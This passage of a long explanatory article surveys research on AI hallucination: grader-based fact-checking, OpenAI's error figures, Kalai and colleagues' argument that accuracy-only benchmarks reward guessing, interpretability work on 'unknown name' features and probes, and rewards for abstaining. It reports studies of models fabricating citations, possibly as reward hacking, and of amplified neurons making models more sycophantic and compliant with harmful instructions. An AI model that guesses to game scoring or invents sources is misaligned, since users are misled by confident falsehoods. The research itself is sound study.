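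Later work has made these checkers faster and tested them on harder material. VeriFastScore (2025) trains one small model to split an answer into claims and check them in a single pass, about 6.6 times as fast as its predecessor, VeriScore. The two checkers' scores correlate at 0.94 for whole chatbots but only 0.80 for individual answers. These correlations measure only how closely the checkers agree, and both could be wrong.

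Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of a checker's accuracy, because experts make mistakes too. For *DeepFact* (2026), researchers asked specialists with doctoral-level knowledge to judge claims from long AI-written research reports, and hid among these some claims whose correct labels were already known. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, so a checker that always agreed with them would have got the other 39.2% wrong. After four rounds of reviewing disputed labels along with a machine's evidence, the specialists reached 90.9%.

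### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

For its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), the technical report released with the model, OpenAI checked chatbot answers to prompts that resemble real users' questions. A grading model with web access extracted the claims from each answer and looked for errors. Humans who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans.

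Aigazine, an AI news site, reported the results for three models in late 2025:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns are compatible because the chance of an error grows with the number of claims in an answer. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven or eight claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error.

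When error rates are this low, the grader has to be very accurate. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, a grader that catches 8 of them but also flags 1% of the true claims will report about 18 errors, almost twice the real number, and about 10 of those will be false alarms. Such a grader would be right about nearly 99% of the claims, far better than the 75% agreement that OpenAI measured. A reported rate of 0.8% can still help to compare models marked by the same grader, but it is a poor guide to how many false claims users see.

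OpenAI tests newer models on a harder set of prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on real, de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning, but warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

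Choosing prompts this way favours new models somewhat. Every conversation in the set contains an error by an earlier model, and a new model that was no better overall would still avoid some of those errors by luck. Users also report only the errors they notice, so an invented section 14 that a resident believed would never enter the set.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then changed them back by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. But a few points is most of a 4.2% rate, and the change also affects the comparison between the models: Astra's error rate was about a third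 of Sol's by the first pair of figures and about a fifth by the second. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any detail about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

The improvement itself is probably real, since AA-Omniscience, which OpenAI doesn't run, also shows a large drop between the same two models.

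### Questions about government services

Where an official source covers the whole subject, a machine can check answers against that source instead of the open web. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, did this with CitizenQuery-UK. The ODI generated more than 22,000 questions that a member of the public might ask, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, and matched each to an answer from gov.uk, the British government's website. It tested models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer versions.

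The models were generally accurate, but accuracy varied widely between questions, and every model gave some badly wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could cause a parent needless expense and worry. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Smaller models often did about as well as larger ones.

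Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models answer more briefly. The ODI takes this as a sign that models do not give gov.uk priority over other sources. Another possible explanation is that long answers contain many safe, general statements, and cutting these leaves a larger share of specific claims, which are the most likely to be wrong. A measure based on the share of correct claims can therefore favour padding. Checking whether an answer includes what the reader needs requires a separate measure of coverage.

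### What machine graders miss

A grader can share the errors of the model it grades. Both may have learned the same popular misconception from similar training text. Web access helps, but the grader may find the same bad page that the model used. A grader that took the Radio France satire behind Gemini's answer about Elon Musk at face value would have counted the claims as supported. A related problem is that a grader may favour models from its own family. To reduce this bias in its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among three models from different companies. AA-Omniscience uses a single OpenAI model as its grader, but bias matters less there because the answer key leaves little room for opinion.

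Some checkers look only for signs that the model under test was uncertain, without consulting any evidence. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more readily than confident errors, which give readers less warning. The detection methods were worst at catching errors that persisted through every rewording.

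Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error. ChatGPT's sentence about Merseyside Police put two events in the wrong order. A checker might split it into "the police reopened the investigation" and "a court cleared Peter Sullivan", which are both true, and miss the mistake.

Other claims are true but wrong for the person asking. In the ODI's test, Qwen3-32B told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment, the British system for personal tax returns. The model answered without finding out the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. If the date is correct, a claim checker that sees only the sentence about the deadline will pass it.

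Answer keys contain mistakes and go out of date. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions and estimated that about 3% of the set was flawed. In 2025 researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions, after finding wrong answers and near-duplicates in the original. An outdated key, like Larkmoor's old price list, makes up-to-date answers count as errors. SimpleQA avoids this by leaving out facts that change, so a model could get every question right and still quote last year's fee.

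## Why does training leave models guessing?

Even the best model on AA-Omniscience guesses wrongly more often than it declines. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer an explanation in an April 2026 *Nature* paper. They argue that pretraining produces models that make errors about rarely mentioned facts, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach these models to say "I don't know", but the best-known tests give no credit for that answer, so developers have a reason to keep their models guessing. The paper proves the claim about pretraining mathematically, but finished chatbots don't meet the proof's assumptions. The claim about tests is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

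### A quiz about valid statements

The proof compares having a model generate statements with having it label them as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements it labels come from the training text, which the proof assumes has no errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random, such as a real person's name with the wrong birthday. The statement "I don't know" counts as valid.

Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. Let $|E|$ be the number of possible errors and $|V|$ the number of valid statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, its label is "valid", and otherwise "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

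$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?") is the share of the quiz it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of the training text those statements make up.

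The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the quiz, so each possible error accounts for $1/(2|E|)$ of the questions. The model labels an error "valid" only if it generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that share. The model can also label a valid statement "error" because it gives the statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the statements below the cutoff have the same total probability as in the training text. The valid ones can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

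Suppose a model mislabels 10% of the answers in a quiz that asks whether given replies about people's birthdays are valid. When the model generates birthdays itself, its error rate is at least twice that, or 20%, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones. Each person has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong birthdays, so this correction is about half a percentage point. The second correction is for miscalibration, and it is zero if the model is perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore get birthdays wrong at least 19% of the time.

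Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, scaling up or down the probabilities above the cutoff would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining adjusts the weights until such easy improvements run out.

The expected number of errors therefore depends on how hard the quiz is. Spelling follows patterns, so models learn to tell right from wrong and rarely misspell a word. Other tasks follow patterns that the model handles poorly. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D. Other facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn.

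### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the researchers can estimate the error rate from the training text. Suppose the text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those birthdays appear only once. So many single mentions suggest that the text leaves out many other birthdays. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes the share of a sample that occurs exactly once as the approximate chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday mentions would therefore be for people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

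A model's output can't depend on a birthday it never saw in training, so the proof can treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training finished. A calibrated model still states a date for these people as often as similar text does, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, however it is trained.

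The facts seen once in training only help estimate the error rate, and the model may know all of them. Kalai and colleagues describe an idealised learner that memorises every birthday it sees, even if it sees it only once, and guesses only the rest. Its error rate is still close to 20%.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

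where $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With a billion examples about birthdays, the two middle terms take off about one percentage point. With a million, they take off more than twelve, and the bound says much less.

The theory fits the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since training text repeats them constantly. It fits invented references less well, because training text tends to mention books and articles several times, yet models often make up references. The researchers suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue.

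Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The increase was only half as large because calibration also got worse, which the bound allows for.

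Hallucination also rose with the share of one-off facts in four small language models that Miao and Kearns trained on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut one model's hallucinations by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had already learned, so it strayed less often into ones it hadn't. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and nobody should expect the 40% to carry over to a modern chatbot. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it.)

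Removing one-off facts from training would also make models less useful for scientific discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on more one-off facts made more correct discoveries. The original theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some guesses far better than others. A chemist may welcome one discovery for every wrong guess, but that error rate would be too high for someone asking about a parking permit.

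### Why "I don't know" loses

Training after pretraining can teach a chatbot to decline to answer, so the proof doesn't mean a finished chatbot has to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage declining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model that picks a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" is certain to get zero. Whatever the model believes, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so guessing never has a lower expected score than declining.

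The researchers looked at ten influential benchmarks, including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so even there a guess may score higher than "I don't know".

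Accuracy can be misleading because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% and GPT-5-mini to 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

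A penalty for wrong answers changes what pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - L(1-p)$$

points from answering. This is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If its chance is 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, and should decline.

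| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Penalties like these are an old idea, and some school exams use them. AA-Omniscience's net score amounts to a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and they call this approach an *open rubric*. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong acronym. A model given the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and hold back where errors do more harm. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test while they compete on accuracy.

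### An experiment on four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four models to see how scoring affects a consistency check that reduces hallucinations. Each model answered every question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. The first answer was kept if they agreed and replaced with "I don't know" if they didn't.

The check removed many wrong answers, but also some right ones. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

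| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although it cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. The check also raised accuracy by one or two points when the question stated that there was no penalty.

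The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the check worked differently there. Declining to answer is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The original check also won when wrong answers were penalised but the question didn't say so, so its advantage didn't depend on stating the rule. Stating the rule did help the models without the check. GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

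The models still responded too weakly to high stakes. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty outside tests.

### Do tests cause the guessing?

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a useful method, but not that any developer has dropped such a method for that reason. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also suggests that developers can resist the pressure from leaderboards.

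*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training set restored much of the refusal behaviour, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Rewarding right answers can evidently train a model out of saying that a question has no answer, but the study doesn't show that public leaderboards lead developers to choose that reward.

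Models can invent references more often after later stages of training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at successive stages of training on questions about law, medicine and other research. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance that a reply contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after the last stage. Asking for at least two citations raised the rate in the later models from 34% to 74%, averaged over all the questions.

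Most of this rise came from training on demonstrations, before the stages that use rewards, although it looks like what a reward for well-sourced answers would produce. The pretrained models also seldom cited anything, so they had few chances to invent a source. A model trained to follow instructions tends to produce references when a user asks for them, whether or not it has learned any real ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause but that proving it would require changing the reward during training. He also notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives without separating their effects in an experiment.

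### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers hold that better incentives can't solve the problem, because hallucination is inevitable. A result from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, shows that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training. Suzuki (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepts this result but proves that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. Both results can be true because a model can fail on infinitely many inputs that people almost never enter.

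Xu objects that Suzuki's result holds only if future questions resemble the training data, which isn't guaranteed in the real world. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects its daily feed until the day the farmer kills it. A learner that generalises from past experience will sometimes be wrong, and so will a second model that checks the first, because it has to generalise too.

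Kalai and colleagues answer that a model can abstain. A program that answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies only that such a program must be poorly calibrated in the sense used in the proof, and further training can make a model poorly calibrated in that sense. The bound therefore applies to models that still imitate their training text closely, as they do after pretraining, and is little guide to how often a finished chatbot has to be wrong.

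The answer is correct, but a program like that would be of little use. Xu notes that someone who tells a machine that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x expects it to work out 1 × 2, even though nobody has given it that answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by declining every question, so what matters is how many questions it can answer while never hallucinating. Developers can reduce false answers by accepting more refusals, but they can't have a model that answers every open-ended question and is never wrong.

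*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model can only guess, so incentives merely change the style of its guesses. A model does produce "I don't know" by predicting tokens, as it does any other text, but readers see a large difference in how often models decline to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini declined under 3%.

### Wrong answers about familiar facts

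Models also make errors about facts they have learned, which a theory of unseen facts can't explain. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to strong associations that override the details of the question. In one example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, even though the car has to be there.

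For a larger test, the researchers wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact to each description that ruled out one of the scientists. The models had to pick the right scientist from the two names without searching the web. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The researchers also asked about the two deciding facts separately. Depending on the model and its settings, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had got both facts right. When the question included profiles of both scientists, most models made no errors.

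These results show that missing knowledge is not the only cause of false answers. They don't refute Kalai and colleagues, who accept that models can also make errors because they represent a task badly. The models had to choose between two names, so the test can't show whether they would have declined to answer if they could. Hu and colleagues also say the test doesn't cover facts that models invent because they lack knowledge.

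Every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which is the opposite of what we would expect if famous names simply crowded out obscure ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that narrower associations, such as between a person and a prize, lead models to the wrong name. This explanation is also unproven, because they tested commercial models from the outside, without access to the training data, and couldn't observe how common those associations were or how the models used them.

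## What happens inside a model when it makes up a fact?

Hu and colleagues had to infer causes from the answers of commercial models. Researchers who can read a model's internal activity have traced some made-up facts to cases where the model recognises a name, which switches off its tendency to decline, but has no fact to give. They have not found an internal sign that marks every error. Most of their work covers short factual questions and small or outdated models, so it may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

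### How researchers read a model's activity

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises the list layer by layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that uses 2,048 numbers per token and has 28 layers. Units called neurons do much of the revising, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

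To make the model's activity easier to interpret, researchers train a second network to rewrite it as a combination of many patterns, with only a few active at a time. They call these patterns features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

A feature's label is a guess until someone tests it, so researchers strengthen or weaken the feature while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". When they weakened the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The features for the state therefore affect the answer.

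### A default to decline

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another almost only on unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

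The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It declined to answer some without any intervention. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature from its weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

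The "unknown" feature also affects how the model looks up facts. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy information about a name to the place where the answer begins. They draw less on unknown names than on known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less even on a name the model knew.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small model from October 2024. When continuing plain text, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could not find such a sports figure.

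The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates them, so declining seems to be the default. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. The name "Michael Jordan" activates those "known" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The table lists what happened when the researchers intervened.

| Question | Usual reply | Intervention | New reply |
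|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Still doesn't decline |
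| Name a paper by Josh Batson. | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy. | Names a famous paper he did not write | Weaken "known answer" features | Declines, if the change is large enough |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Batson, who worked on the study, is less well known. Karpathy's name activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. That was enough to hold back the "can't answer" features, although the model could not name one of his papers and instead gave the title of a landmark paper in his field. Recognising a name is a poor test of whether the model knows a particular fact about the person, so asking about a famous person can be riskier than asking about an obscure one.

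These cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it causes hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal strength, and their failed attempt to make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan suggests that their account leaves out other parts of the mechanism.

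Kazei's experiments suggest that the switch controls how a reply begins more than what the model knows. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state towards refusal made it open its replies with the words it normally uses to decline, but it went on to decline in only about a third of cases and answered in the rest. Supplying the opening words without changing the hidden state worked just as well. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into made-up answers but left correct answers correct. All 147 of the model's refusals had been to questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. A recent date may therefore trigger refusal in this model more than an unfamiliar name does.

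### Neurons that predict a made-up answer

Other researchers collect a model's right and wrong answers, record its activity for each, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *H-Neurons* with trivia questions and six open models, using a method that forces the probe to rely on very few neurons. The probe needed no more than 0.035% of the neurons in any model. The researchers then tested the same probes on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

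| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78% | 76% | 91% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81% | 70% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 74% | 97% |

The percentages are the share of answers that each probe classified correctly. Probes built on the same number of random neurons scored 56% to 68% on trivia. But in Mistral 7B, the probe on random neurons scored 81% on invented things, so much of that model's 91% depends little on which neurons were chosen. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B failed completely on invented things.

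When Gao and colleagues amplified the chosen neurons, the models generally became more compliant: they accepted more false premises, gave in more often to users who wrongly corrected them, and followed more harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect a tendency to go along with the user, and that making up facts is one result of this tendency. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, before any chat training, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that the problem starts in pretraining.

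*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and found that probes could still detect wrong answers. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma's probe scored 0.81 on trivia using only nine of the model's 348,160 neurons. The test was easier than real use, because the researchers kept only the questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none.

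They found much less support for the idea that these neurons cause hallucinations. Switching off the nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The grader counted a refusal as an error, so lower accuracy could mean that the model was declining more and inventing less. Of the 22 neurons that the method picked across three sets of questions, 19 had a close match among the neurons it had passed over, and none was picked for all three sets. The method seems to pick a few neurons from large groups that act together, and a different sample of questions would produce different ones.

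How well a probe worked on other subjects depended on the subject it was trained on. The probe trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, higher than its score on trivia. The probe trained on biomedical questions scored 0.97 on that subject but only 0.63 on trivia.

### What a probe adds

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about truth. It may only have learned to recognise hard questions, which can be identified from their wording.

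Kazei tested for this by comparing probes, which read the model's hidden state before the first word of the answer, with classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its wording and expected difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B declined or wrongly answered 549 of 784 questions. On those 549, its probe was 7.4 percentage points better than the best classifier at predicting whether the model would decline or answer wrongly. Gemma 2 2B's probe was 16.3 points better on the questions that Gemma declined or got wrong. But Qwen's probe had almost no advantage in predicting whether an answer would be right. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe for correct answers beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets and kept most of its predictive power on new ones. The other two models' probes largely failed on new question sets.

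The finished answer also offers clues that a fact is made up. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the catalogue codes of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and checked whether the codes existed. Their first detector used everything visible from outside the model, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004. For Qwen, the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. Hidden states helped more in detecting Llama's errors on multiple-choice questions, where they raised AUROC by 0.039.

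In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), simple measures such as an answer's length and completeness scored 0.95, while the hidden states of a model with four billion weights scored 0.82. The models often failed in an obvious way, by writing fragments. Hidden states may be more useful for choosing between answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states added little across questions once the detector accounted for difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

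Models may not have a single internal signal for "this is correct". *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared the signals that probes found for school science, biology and popular misconceptions. In two of three small models, these signals were almost unrelated. A probe trained on science questions worked on some other academic subjects but not on misconceptions. The researchers have since given the paper a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

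### Never stored, or stored and not recalled?

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it and failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to where the fact appears and having it either continue the text or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the text, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two reversed it, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" To pass the recall test, the model had to answer each of the four correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

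GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning first cut that share to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that such models had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63% of the rare ones without reasoning, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder when the models had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose it from a list.

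Smaller models are more likely to lack the fact. The version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Most studies of hidden states use models near the lower end of that range, so the made-up answers they examine probably result from missing facts more often than a large chatbot's do.

"Stored" here describes what a model can do when given a helpful passage, and some passages may have made the answer easier to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude such cases. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, so the results are little evidence about facts such as a council's parking fee or a private person's birthday. Calderon and colleagues tested the models without examining their hidden states, so their results can't explain why recall fails. Rare names might weaken the lookup of facts, as Ferrando and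 colleagues saw in Gemma, but confirming that would require access to a large model's hidden states.

Some errors don't come from a failure to store or recall a fact. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about driving to the car wash, where the question itself rules out the tempting answer. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

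## Can models be trained to say that they do not know?

Yes, developers can make a model decline to answer more often by changing what its training rewards. In experiments on small models, this more than halved wrong answers to factual questions and modestly reduced right ones. It is harder to make a model decline only when it would have been wrong, and some methods have produced models that refuse questions they could easily answer. Leading models released in 2026 differ widely in how often they decline, and at least one almost never does.

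### A reward for "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning on factual questions usually rewards a right answer and treats every other reply as a failure. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this right-or-wrong reward with one that has three values:

| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

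The three-valued reward amounts to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

During training, the model writes several replies to the same question. Replies that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing. With the three-valued reward, the average is −0.5 and training favours "I don't know". If the group instead contains one right answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.5 and training favours the right answer. Training therefore pushes the model to decline questions it mostly gets wrong and answer those it mostly gets right, without anyone having to sort the questions beforehand.

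Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows Llama's average results without retrieved documents.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

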